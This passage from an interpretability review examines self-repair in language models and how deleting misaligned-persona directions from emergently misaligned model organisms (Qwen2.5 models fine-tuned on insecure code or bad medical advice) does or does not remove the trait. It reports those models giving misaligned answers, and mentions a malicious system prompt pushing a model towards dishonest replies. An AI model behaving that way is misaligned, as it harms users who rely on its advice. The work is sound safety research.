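Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, whose heads earlier researchers had chosen and labelled. They used two of the name movers as the core and swapped the two names to make the partner prompt. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the line, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers and the copy-suppression head L10H7.

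L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last of the ten, a second negative name mover in layer 11, had a curved response. The curve became nearly straight when the team held L10H7 at its swapped value along with the core, so the layer 11 head had apparently been responding to the core largely through L10H7.

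The team concludes from this that the well-known backup behaviour is the release of an opposition already present in the normal run. This is convincing for L10H7 but less so for the backup name movers. The slopes of the five add up to only about −0.31, so taking the core from its normal dose to the neutral one would raise their combined contribution by about 0.31. Gong and colleagues saw a rise of 1.11 across all eight backups, though the two studies measure contribution differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

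The interventions also remove different things. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers write, and the neutral dose gives a mixture of the two, but both leave in place whatever the name movers write regardless of the name. If a backup head responds to the loss of a signal that some name has been copied, neither intervention would remove that signal. Zeroing the name movers removes it along with the rest of their output. The earlier finding that most backups hardly react when only the "Mary" direction is deleted fits this reading. The backups may weakly counteract the name itself and still respond much more strongly when the rest of the name movers' output is removed. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law would not describe a unit that has almost no coupling in the normal run and activates only under ablation, and that they have not ruled such units out.

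*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) also found a graded dependence between heads in the same circuit. The study examined activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another. It compared the effect of corrupting a head in a normal run with the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run. The difference between these two effects is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

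In a simple example, either of two heads can supply the answer, and the score is 3 if at least one works and 0 if neither does. Corrupting one head in the normal run leaves the score at 3, an effect of 0. Restoring the same head when both are corrupted raises the score from 0 to 3, an effect of 3. The interaction is the first effect minus the second, 0 − 3 = −3. A researcher who measured only the first effect would conclude that the head does nothing.

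Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the backup heads' low scores in GPT-2 Small to negative interactions of this kind. When they gradually moved the activations of six heads from their normal values to their replacement values, the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Its sign depended on the head's role and was negative for a name mover but positive for one of the earlier heads that steer the name movers. The roughly proportional growth is evidence against a sharp threshold, but it does not confirm the dose law, since many smooth responses look nearly straight over a limited range.

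### Why normalisation looks so small here

Rushing and Nanda had estimated that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5%. The figures are compatible because they come from different operations and are shares of different quantities.

The 30% figure comes from ablations, which usually shorten the residual stream. The dose experiment instead gives the core an activation from the opposite kind of statement or, at extreme doses, one well beyond it. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew longer as the dose became more extreme, so the normalisation reduced what was left.

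The 30% is relative to the removed head's direct effect, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later unit's contribution. That unit, the strongest counterweight in Qwen, contributes −2.86 on true statements in the normal run. At the most extreme dose, the normalisation multiplies its direct contribution by 0.89, which on its own would shrink the opposition by 0.11 × 2.86, or about 0.315. The unit's contribution rose by 6.94, so rescaling explains 4.5% of the rise. At λ = −1, the largest share across all cases was 0.6%. Rescaling cannot turn opposition into support, because it multiplies by a positive number.

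The audit covered 50 statement pairs in each of three models, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that its results do not apply to deletions. Directional ablation is a deletion, so someone removing a trait direction still has to either freeze normalisation or measure its effect.

### Layers that oppose the layer before them

The dose experiment follows a few selected units. Patrawala and colleagues instead looked for opposition between whole layers, using ordinary text and removing nothing from the model. They computed the cosine similarity between the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and the vector that the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

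In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Such values are very unlikely for unrelated vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Real layers use fewer dimensions, and comparing neighbouring layers on different tokens gives a standard deviation of about 0.033. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The opposition is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model and develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%.

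A negative similarity could still arise if both layers responded to the same earlier input. To test this, the team changed the strength of one layer's output before the next layer received it. If a is the vector that a layer adds, the next layer receives

(the stream before that layer) + (1 + α)a

Setting α = 0 gives the normal run, α = 1 doubles the layer's output a, and α = −1 removes it. As α rose, the next layer opposed a more strongly, and the cosine similarity changed almost linearly with α. The next layer therefore responds to the previous layer's output.

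At α = −1 the similarity became positive, most strongly in the early layers. When a was missing from its input, the next layer wrote partly in the direction of a. The line own + γλ has the same form. The later layer has a positive baseline along a, built from the rest of its input. In the normal run a stronger opposing response to a outweighs this baseline, but removing a also removes that response and leaves the baseline.

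However, cosine similarity measures only direction, so this result does not show how much of the missing vector came back. Patrawala and colleagues point out that such a stream never occurs in normal use, and that the positive similarity may come from a self-repair mechanism unrelated to the correction they study. The correction weakens at much larger strengths, similar to how the dose response levels off.

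They then asked whether a layer opposes everything the previous layer wrote or only parts of it. To find out, they used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in the layer's output for any small change in its input. The eigenvalues of a symmetrised version of this matrix describe how the layer responds along particular directions. If a direction has an eigenvalue of −1, the layer writes one unit less along it for each extra unit in the input, which cancels the extra completely. If the eigenvalue is 0.5, the layer adds another half unit, and if it is 0, the layer's output along that direction doesn't change.

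The researchers took 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other and examined the 50 directions along which the earlier layer had written most strongly. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, which means the next layer cancels some directions and strengthens others rather than shrinking the whole output evenly. In 50 cases without such opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. The researchers suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next, which has more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

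The two clusters imply opposite outcomes for an ablation. Removing 2 units along a direction with an eigenvalue of −1 makes the next layer write 2 units more, so the stream ends up where it would have been anyway. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5, the next layer writes 1 unit less, and the total reduction grows to 3 units. These figures are extrapolations, because the Jacobian is accurate to within about 5% for changes below a tenth of the layer's output, and an ablation is not a small change. The 50 directions also account for only a little over 15% of the output's variance. If a later layer fully cancels a direction in the normal run, restoring it after an ablation changes little, since the signal would not have lasted beyond that layer.

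### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, a coupling that is present before any ablation. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. The dose scale accounts for some of the noise. When a researcher replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated text, each replacement is a different dose, so a fixed coupling produces a different amount of repair each time.

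Counterweights in later layers that were already opposing the signal do not account for all of the self-repair. On general text, Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons did the repairing on different tokens. An experiment with one kind of question and one answer position cannot show whether a stable set of counterweights underlies that variation. Normalisation also adds to self-repair after deletion, but it rescales the whole residual stream at once rather than responding to one signal as a counterweight would.

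Evidence from GPT-2 is another reason to expect several causes. Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that the models' use of dropout may be the reason. Yet backup heads are best documented in GPT-2 Small, so its self-repair cannot depend on that opposition. On present evidence, counterweights are the best-measured source of self-repair, and anti-erasure neurons and copy suppression both fit that category. Normalisation contributes separately, and the backup name movers may combine a weak standing coupling with a response that appears only under heavier damage.

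There is little evidence that the dose law extends to a misaligned persona. The four-model experiment scored a single answer token on a task with two possible answers. It tested units whose vocabulary a person can recognise, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the network. The paper lists generative tasks as an open question and mentions the partial recovery of refusal after an ablation only as a conjecture. None of the experiments in this dispute removed a misaligned-trait direction or graded freely written answers.

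A comparable test for a trait direction v would remove a fraction k of the component along it,

h ← h − k(h·v)v

and measure what later layers write along v as k rises from 0 to 1. The dose formula suggests a complication. Suppose that a model's activations measure 10 along v on misaligned answers and 6 on aligned ones. The midpoint is then 8 and Δ is −4, so deleting the whole component is a dose of 2 × 8/(−4) = −4. That goes far beyond the aligned value and outside the range in which the straight line held for the true/false task. In this example, removing 40% of the component would already bring the activation to its aligned level, and a response seen only at full deletion could be a reaction to a state that neither kind of answer produces.

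## What can bring a removed trait signal back, and how it hides the trait's location

A misaligned trait can survive the deletion of its direction v for at least six reasons. Later layers may write along v again, either because they do so in every run or because the deletion changed what they compute, which is self-repair. Other tokens may still hold the signal and pass it on, or the answer may already contain misaligned text for the model to continue. The trait may also use directions besides v, or v may be a poor estimate. A single ablation score can't distinguish these explanations, but they predict different values for the component along v in the layers after the deletion.

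### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has a component s = 10 along v after layer L, and the later layers together write

w = w0 + γs

along v, with w0 = 3 and γ = −0.4. The baseline w0 is what they write whatever the size of s, and γ is how strongly they respond to s. A negative γ is realistic: most of the responsive units that Ahmad and colleagues tested were counterweights, and Patrawala and colleagues saw neighbouring layers oppose each other with nothing removed.

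In the normal run, the later layers write 3 − 4 = −1, so the final component is 9. Three edits give three other values.

| Run | Left at layer L | Later layers write | Final component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Delete v at L alone | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Delete v at L and freeze later writes at their normal values | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Delete v at every layer | 0 | nothing that lasts | 0 |

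The final component is −1 when later writes are frozen and 3 when the later layers are free to respond. The difference of 4 is self-repair, because the later layers stop writing the −4 that had opposed the signal. The final value of 3 comes from independent rewriting, which was also present in the normal run, where the −4 hid it.

To measure self-repair, a researcher has to compare what the later layers write with and without the ablation. The amount of signal left after the ablation is not enough, because signal can remain without any self-repair. If γ were 0, for example, there would be no self-repair, but the normal run would end at 13 and the ablated run would still end at 3.

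This linear sketch omits normalisation, which changes the input to later layers after a deletion even if none of them responds to v. It also cannot represent a backup that switches on only when s is almost gone.

The next table gives the predictions of all six explanations when a researcher deletes v at layer L alone.

| Why the trait survives | Component along v after layer L | What sets this explanation apart |
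|---|---|---|
| Independent rewriting | Returns | Later layers write as much along v as in the normal run |
| Self-repair | Returns | Later layers write more along v than in the normal run |
| Signal at other tokens | Returns through attention, or stays at zero if heads before L have already converted the signal | Deleting v at every token from the first layer on weakens the trait |
| Misaligned text in the context | Builds up before L at each new token and may return after it | Putting aligned text in its place weakens the trait |
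| Other directions | Can stay at zero | The trait persists with no signal along v at any layer |
| Poor estimate of v | Looks small along the estimate | A better estimate removes more of the behaviour |

### Signal held at other tokens

For every token, each attention layer stores keys and values in the K/V cache. Later tokens match against the keys and copy the values. If a researcher deletes v only in the answer's tokens, the signal remains in the prompt's tokens, and a head after layer L can copy it into the answer. The whole baseline of 3 in the example could come from such copying.

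Deleting v at every token, but only at layer L, does not affect heads before L. Those heads have already read the signal and may have turned it into something that does not lie along v, such as a choice of topic. The behaviour can then continue while the component along v stays at zero.

Steering experiments suggest that prompt tokens matter. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a malicious system prompt to push Qwen3.6-27B towards dishonest or dismissive answers, then added vectors to counteract it. Steering every token raised the honesty and compassion scores to about 80, while steering only the response tokens raised honesty to about 50 and compassion to about 65. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern. However, prompt tokens may matter less in a fine-tuned model organism, because its trait is in the weights rather than in a malicious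 prompt.

In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to speak as a terse emergency nurse, then overwrote part of its K/V cache with the cache from the same model speaking as an anxious coding graduate. Replacing the cache in layers 9–20 produced 15.5 phrases typical of the graduate per 100 words, compared with 0.3 for layers 1–8.

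The borrowed cache also held the graduate's own words, so the effect might have come from the text alone. In a control experiment, both caches were built from the same generated tokens and differed only in the persona prompt. The team scored the state at layer 28 on a scale where positive values are closer to the graduate than to the nurse. The score reached 3.60 in the control and 3.83 in the main experiment, so the stored states carry persona information beyond the generated words. The experiments covered only one pair of personas and one question, with ten short answers per condition. Many of the marker phrases are hesitations such as "um", which makes the layer-28 measurement more convincing than the phrase counts.

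*BLOCK-EM* (2026) studied an emergently misaligned model in which misalignment had returned during training despite a block at layer 20. Patching the states of earlier tokens reduced the misalignment more in early layers than in late ones. Patching only the current token's state at layer 20 eliminated it, with every later layer left unchanged. By that layer, the current token had apparently received the information that mattered from earlier tokens. However, the patch replaced the token's whole state, and deleting only one direction there could leave much of that information in place.

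Information can move between tokens very early in a network. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) corrupted some input tokens and patched activations one position at a time to see where the recovery happened. Patching the corrupted positions had the most effect in the first layers, but by layers 3–4 patching the clean positions had more. The experiment corrupted words rather than removing a direction, so it shows only that this route between tokens exists.

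### Recovery partway through an answer

Deleting v also does not change the words the model has already written, which it takes as input when it continues an answer. If an answer has begun by recommending fraud, those words may lead the model to give more advice of that kind. The layers before L then rebuild the trait signal at each new token. A researcher can check for this by replacing the start of the answer with aligned text while keeping the deletion in place.

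Text can also bring a model back to its usual behaviour. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while adding the direction of an unrelated concept at every generated token. They set the strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still on.

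Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved 3.8% of its 4,877 steered answers. The four smaller models each did so in less than 1% of theirs, and none of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The measure misses any recovery that the model doesn't announce in words.

The off-topic words can trigger a restart without steering, and steering hinders the correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered ones.

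How the model stays on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain. On a separate relevance scale, steered continuations scored 8.7 without any opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the network. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not reduce successful restarts.

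Recovery across tokens differs from self-repair within one forward pass, where later layers change their output while the model is still computing a single token. It depends on words the model has already produced, so it would not appear in an experiment that scores one next token, and it can't cause a change in later layers on the first token of an answer. McKenzie and colleagues also contrast the restarts with the silent compensation of the Hydra effect.

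An edit can also disappear between tokens without any correction. Sun and colleagues pushed the state at layer 24 or 28 towards the graduate persona at every step. By the next step, the state had moved back by 98–100% of the push, in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.90 to −0.93). The match was much looser for a weaker type of push. The paper calls this movement a restoring response, but a simpler explanation also fits. An edit late in the network does not change what the lower layers have stored, so the next token starts from almost the same inputs as it would have without the edit.

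Steering does not always wear off over an answer. *VERS* (2026) added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to make a reasoning model express less doubt, and the effect was as strong at the end of the answers as at the beginning.

None of these experiments removed a misaligned trait. In McKenzie's experiment, the model returned to the question it had been asked, as its training favours. In a misaligned model organism, training favours misaligned answers, so a similar process might bring the trait back. McKenzie and colleagues list steering along safety-relevant concepts as an open question.

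### Other directions and poor estimates

Jalal-Kamali deleted a direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B to stop later layers from writing the signal back. The behaviour studied was harmless, with the model asking a clarifying question instead of carrying out a mildly objectionable request. The number of replies that did this fell from 21 to 9 on one half of the 100 prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other. No layer received any signal along the deleted direction, so neither independent rewriting nor self-repair along it can explain the 14 remaining replies.

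Estimation error could explain part of the remainder. Jalal-Kamali estimated the direction separately from each half of the prompts, and the two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If their errors are independent, each estimate has a cosine of about √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with the direction that unlimited data would give. Removing either estimate would then leave 1 − 0.82 = 18% of the signal along the unlimited-data direction.

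The two halves could agree because they share a bias. Prompts that drew clarifying questions were also more ambiguous, and a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had written none of the replies predicted them with 72% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The direction may therefore partly encode ambiguity. Different directions can also predict the replies well. A second estimation method predicted them about as well as the first, but its two estimates had a cosine of only 0.29.

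A poor estimate of the trait direction v can make a failed deletion look successful. In the worked example, suppose the estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with the true v. Deleting it removes 0.8² = 64% of the true signal and leaves 3.6 at layer L. The later layers then write 3 − 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.56, so the final component along the true v is about 5.2. The component along the estimate falls from 7.2 to about 1.2, a drop of more than 80%, although the true signal has fallen by less than half.

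Even a precisely estimated direction may cover only part of a trait. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the persona directions of Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They first rescaled the activations, a step called whitening, because a few dominant dimensions can make unrelated directions look alike. The directions from medical advice and code then had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

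Noise does not explain these differences, because estimates from two halves of one model's answers agreed at about 0.98. Retraining on the code data with another random seed gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a subspace with a partly shared component. Deleting one direction from such a subspace would probably leave some misalignment even if no later layer compensates.

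### Four errors about where the trait is

Self-repair can make the layer that carries the trait look unimportant. In the worked example, layer L holds a signal of 10, but deleting it lowers the final component by only 6, from 9 to 3. In general, deleting a signal of size s lowers the final component by (1 + γ)s. If a second site contributed 7 and no later layer opposed it, deleting that contribution would lower the final component by 7, so the site would rank above L. With γ = −0.9, deleting the signal at L would lower the final component only from 4 to 3, and a researcher might rule the layer out.

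Self-repair can make the trait appear to originate in the layer that writes the signal back. Suppose one later layer, M, does all the later writing. After the deletion at L, the remaining 3 comes entirely from M, and a second deletion just after M brings it to 0. But in the normal run M writes −1 and slightly weakens the trait, so these results don't show that the trait originates there. Deleting v at one layer at a time also makes M look like the source. A deletion after M lowers the final component by 9, compared with 6 for a deletion at L, because M's later position means the deletion removes everything that has accumulated by then.

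The fraction of the component that survives a deletion doesn't measure how much of the trait another source supplies in the normal run. Deletion at L leaves a third of the component (3 out of 9), and this baseline of 3 does have a source other than s. But in the normal run the later layers write −1 overall, so they do not supply a third of the final signal. The surviving fraction isn't evidence of a second direction either, because deleting v at every layer leaves 0.

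Similarly, two thirds of the misalignment survived when Nadaf deleted the persona subspace at three layers during generation, but this remainder need not come from a separate mechanism. When Nadaf applied the same deletion to a model organism built from a single steering direction, none of 2,800 answers was misaligned, so the deletion can remove a simple version of the trait. Fine-tuning may spread the trait over more directions, or it may train layers after the last deletion to write along the same directions. We can't tell which from the surviving rate.

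The frozen run in the example ends at −1, on the opposite side of zero from the trait, because freezing has kept an opposing −4 in place after the signal it opposed has gone. This overcorrection is also easy to misread as evidence that deleting v makes the model actively aligned, or that the later layers contain a safety mechanism.

When the later layers are free to respond, a strong reaction to v can make its effect appear reversed. With γ = −1.2, the normal run ends at 10 + 3 − 12 = 1, and deleting v at L raises the final component to 3. From the result alone, v would seem to protect against misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reported a similar rise when researchers deleted an insecure-code direction from a medical organism. Overcorrection could be the cause, or the direction may have been wrong for that organism. Measuring what the later layers write along v, with and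 without the deletion, would help distinguish these explanations.

### When self-repair becomes an excuse

A researcher can also use self-repair to defend a wrong hypothesis. If misalignment falls after v is deleted, they say that v carries the trait. If misalignment stays the same, they say the model repaired itself, and if it rises, they say the model overcorrected. Because this reasoning fits every result, the experiment can't show whether v carries the trait.

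The claim that a trait survived through self-repair becomes testable once the researcher specifies that the repair happens along v, the deleted trait direction. After v is deleted at layer L, the component along v should return in later layers, those layers should write more along v than they do in the normal run, and deleting the returned component should reduce the misalignment. If the component does not return, repair along v cannot be the reason the trait survived.

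The clearest way to refute rewriting along v as the explanation for the trait's survival is to delete v at every layer and every token. If the answers stay coherent and the misalignment rate does not change, the trait does not need v. Jalal-Kamali's result is intermediate. Deleting the direction at all layers removed most of the behaviour, so the direction mattered, but the misaligned replies that remained need another explanation.

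A returning component is weak evidence by itself. Neighbouring layers often oppose each other anyway, so deleting a direction unrelated to misalignment may also change what later layers write along it. A wrong direction could show the same gap of 4 as in the worked example. Researchers therefore need to repeat the measurement with control directions that carry a similar amount of signal, and to show that the returned component affects behaviour. A random direction is a lenient control because it usually carries much less of the residual stream than a direction the model uses, so deleting it gives later layers little to respond to.

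Later layers may have restored the behaviour through other directions after v was deleted, since self-repair means restoring a lost effect by any route. Anyone defending v on these grounds would have to identify the components that changed after the deletion and show that returning them to their normal output lowers the misalignment. Gong and colleagues did this for the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. It is harder for a persona, because later layers computed their normal output while the trait signal was present, so restoring that output could bring back some of the misaligned behaviour.

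Comparing two deletions in the same model can also show that self-repair is an unlikely explanation for a failed deletion. In a model trained on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from about 21% to about 10% by deleting the model's own persona direction, while a random control stayed near 22%. Deleting a direction taken from a model trained on different data did not remove the behaviour. If self-repair caused that failure, one would have to explain why later layers compensated so much better for the loss of the other model's direction than for the loss of the model's own. The other model's direction was more likely the wrong one for this model.

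## Removing the direction at one layer, several layers or every layer of a misaligned model

If researchers delete the trait direction at one layer, later layers can write along it again. Deleting it at more layers can prevent this, but it does more damage to the model and reveals less about where the trait is located. Experiments on misaligned models have deleted the direction at one layer, a few layers and every layer, removing between about a third and nearly all of the misalignment.

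### One layer or a band of layers

A one-layer ablation deletes v after layer L at every token, including those the model generates. Layer L + 1 receives no signal along v, but layer L + 2 may receive some, because layer L + 1 can write along v.

If removing the direction stops the misbehaviour, the later layers are not rewriting enough of the signal to sustain it. If the misbehaviour continues, all six explanations for the trait's survival remain possible.

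Deleting v at every layer in a band, say layers 20 to 30, removes whatever each of those layers writes along v before the next layer reads it. Only the layers after the band can then restore the signal, and that may be too late to matter. If the last third of a network mostly puts into words a plan that earlier layers have formed, a persona signal that returns there can't change the plan.

A band works this way only if its layers are consecutive. In a 48-layer model, Nadaf deletes directions at layers 18, 24 and 30. Anything that layers 19 to 23 write along those directions stays in the residual stream until the deletion at layer 24, and the layers in between can read it. More than a third of the network comes after the last deletion.

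Deleting the direction only from a layer's final output can leave a smaller gap inside the layer. In many models the MLP runs after the attention heads, so it can still read what the heads have just written. Deleting the direction both before and after each MLP, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, closes this gap.

### Every layer

In the simplest version, the researcher estimates a single vector v at one layer, often near the middle, and removes the activations' projection onto v at every layer. No layer then receives any signal along v, whichever part of the model produced it.

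The design assumes that the trait lies along the same direction at every layer. If the direction at layer 60 has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the one at layer 40, deleting the layer-40 direction at layer 60 removes only 0.5² = 25% of the signal there.

The alternative is to estimate a separate vector for each layer and delete it only at that layer. This can track a trait whose direction changes with depth, but it loses the guarantee that comes with a shared vector. Layer 30 might write along the direction estimated for layer 40, and the deletion at layer 31 would leave most of that in place until layer 40. The edit is also larger, because it can remove 48 different dimensions in one pass through a 48-layer model. A fair control would therefore also delete a different random direction at each layer.

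### Concept scrubbing

Separate vectors have another weakness if the researcher estimates them all from the unedited model. The deletions at layers 1 to 29 change the stream at layer 30, but the layer-30 vector was estimated from the unchanged stream. If a layer compensates for the missing signal by writing it along a direction that carried none of it in the unedited model, deleting the layer-30 vector will not remove it.

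Concept scrubbing, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by fitting the deletions in order:

1. Take examples labelled for the concept and collect their activations at the first layer.
2. Fit an edit that removes the concept from those activations. Belrose's team used a method called LEACE, which finds the smallest change that leaves no linear classifier able to predict the label better than a constant guess.
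3. Apply the edit, run the next layer on the edited activations, and fit a new edit to what comes out.
4. Repeat this up to the last layer.

Each new fit therefore includes any compensation for the earlier deletions that a linear classifier can detect. The team used the procedure to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech.

For a misaligned persona, the two labels would be "aligned" and "misaligned", so LEACE would remove one dimension per layer. It also leaves the average activation unchanged, so the removed component is set to its average value rather than zero.

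Nadaf lists this work as a precursor to the ablations now used on misaligned models. In an older precursor, researchers train a classifier to detect a concept, project out the direction it uses, and repeat the process with a new classifier. The inference-time experiments described below did not refit their directions after each deletion, so they could miss a misaligned model compensating along a new direction.

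### Several directions at once

A trait may also occupy more than one direction at the same layer. To delete k directions together, the researcher puts k perpendicular unit vectors into the columns of a matrix Q and computes

h ← h − QQᵀh

The vectors must be perpendicular because overlapping ones would remove some of the same signal twice. For example, h = (10, 5) has a dot product of 10 with each of the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so subtracting both components gives (10, 5) − (10, 0) − (6, 8) = (−6, −3). But the two vectors span the whole plane, so removing both directions should leave (0, 0). Subtracting the components along (1, 0) and the perpendicular vector (0, 1), which span the same plane, gives that result.

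Nadaf's vectors come from a singular value decomposition, which takes a set of difference vectors and finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of their combined length. The ablation removes up to four of these directions at each of the three layers.

Removing a subspace instead of a single direction addresses the objection that the trait lies along several directions, provided the subspace contains them. But removing more directions does not always weaken a behaviour further. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) deleted directions from a band of layers in a Llama model. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 97% to 80% with three directions removed, but was 92% with five.

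| Deletion | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| v at one layer | Signal along v passing straight to the next layer | Rewriting by any later layer |
| v across a band | Rewriting within the band | Rewriting after the band |
| One shared v at every layer | Rewriting along v at any depth | A trait that lies along other directions at other depths |
| A separate v for each layer | Signal along each layer's own estimate | Directions that carry the trait only after earlier deletions |
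| Concept scrubbing | Signal that a linear classifier can detect in the fitting data | Nonlinear signal, or signal that the fitting data lacks |
| A subspace | Signal along any direction inside it | Directions outside it, and rewriting at layers without a deletion |

### One layer against every layer in the same organism

The clearest comparison comes from 2025 work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, as reported by Nadaf. Their model gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. They estimated a difference-of-means direction at layer 24. Deleting it at that layer alone lowered the rate to 4%, and deleting it at every layer lowered the rate to 0.25%.

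Deleting the direction at one layer removed about three quarters of the misalignment, and deleting it at every layer removed nearly all of it. Nadaf's summary gives no coherence scores or random-direction control for these two figures, so it is unclear how much of the final drop from 4% to 0.25% came from removing the trait and how much from disturbing the model at every layer.

Deleting the direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two organisms trained on other data with other adapter designs. Drake and Eberstadt had no such success when they took a direction from a low-rank code organism and deleted it from a medical organism in which they had retrained all the weights. The training methods may explain the difference, since Soligo's organisms were all low-rank fine-tunes of one released model.

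### A band and every layer in a 32-billion-parameter model

Drake and Eberstadt made their medical model organism by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice. They chose it for the ablation because its high misalignment rate left plenty to remove. Their insecure-code organism, trained the same way, was almost never misaligned.

The persona direction was estimated from the model's own answers, and each condition used 800 sampled answers to eight open-ended questions. Deleting the direction only in the layer band where the effect peaked reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Coherence was similar with no deletion, with this deletion and with a random one, so the model did not simply become less able to answer.

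Deleting the direction at every layer reduced misalignment further, to 3.1%, but made the answers less coherent. This complicates the comparison because Drake and Eberstadt report misaligned answers as a share of all answers, so a loss of coherence alone lowers the rate.

Incoherence could account for the whole difference only if the share of coherent answers under the every-layer deletion fell to roughly 3.1/9.8, or about a third, of its level under the band deletion. This estimate assumes that the every-layer deletion changed the model's disposition no more than the band deletion did, and that incoherence affected aligned and misaligned answers equally. If coherence fell by less, it would explain only part of the drop, and the rest would come from the wider deletion's effect on the model's disposition.

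The experiment used a single fine-tuning run and eight questions, which cover a narrow range of situations. But the fall from 21.4% to 9.8% on 800 answers is far too large to be sampling noise, and the random control makes generic damage an unlikely cause. The result is good evidence that much of the trait in this model depends on the direction, but weaker evidence about how much of the remaining trait depends on later layers writing along the direction again.

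### A subspace at three layers in a 14-billion-parameter model

Nadaf extracted the subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any misalignment training, then deleted it from a published model organism built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while the organism generated answers. The misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. Nadaf reports a relative reduction of 36.0%, with a 95% interval from 16.6% to 51.9%. Deleting a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers gave a rate of 28.2%.

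The interval is wide because the 700 answers come from 83 groups of related prompts, and Nadaf treats each group as one observation. Answers within a group are not independent tests. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to a half.

Nadaf points out that the random control is lenient. A random four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional stream holds, on average, less than 0.1% of the stream's squared length, while the persona subspace holds much more. Nadaf did not run a control with a subspace that the model uses as much as the persona subspace.

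The subspace also overlaps with a direction that separates the model's default assistant character from other characters, with an average cosine of 0.565. Deleting the subspace may therefore work partly by weakening the assistant character in general. Nadaf tested this by removing the overlap first, but only when deleting the subspace during fine-tuning.

This deletion may have removed less than Drake and Eberstadt's because Nadaf's subspace came from the model before fine-tuning. It may therefore fit the fine-tuned model less well than a direction taken from that model's own answers. The layers between the three edited ones could also have restored some of what was deleted. The two studies also used different models, training methods and questions, so their percentages do not show which deletion is better.

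Deleting the direction at every layer in a continuous band would test whether rewriting between the edited layers matters. Nadaf had already collected the difference vectors needed for this at 24 consecutive layers, from 12 to 35. If deleting at all 24 layers removed far more misalignment than deleting at three, without reducing coherence, the three-layer edit was too sparse. If it removed about the same amount, most of the remaining misalignment would probably come from other directions or from layers after the band.

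### Every layer of a model that evades questions

Jalal-Kamali ran the best-documented every-layer ablation, but it targeted Llama's evasive clarifying questions, which are not misalignment. Jalal-Kamali took a single vector from layer 40, at the last token of the prompt, and removed it at all 80 layers.

Each half of the prompts was used to estimate a direction, which was then tested on the other half. In the first test, 14 of the 50 replies changed from evasive to not evasive and 2 changed the other way. In the second, 18 changed from evasive to not evasive and none changed the other way.

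In two tests, deleting a random direction at every layer left 19 and 23 evasive replies, compared with 21 and 23 without the deletion. The deletion changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one test and 44 in the other, so it did affect the model, but it rarely changed whether the model evaded the request.

Jalal-Kamali did not run the ablation at one layer, so the study does not show how much of the direction later layers would have restored. In a related experiment, Jalal-Kamali subtracted a fixed multiple of v at layer 40 alone. At the largest setting, the replies were still fluent and evasive ones fell from 20 of 50 to none. The behaviour did not return even though half of the network came after the edit.

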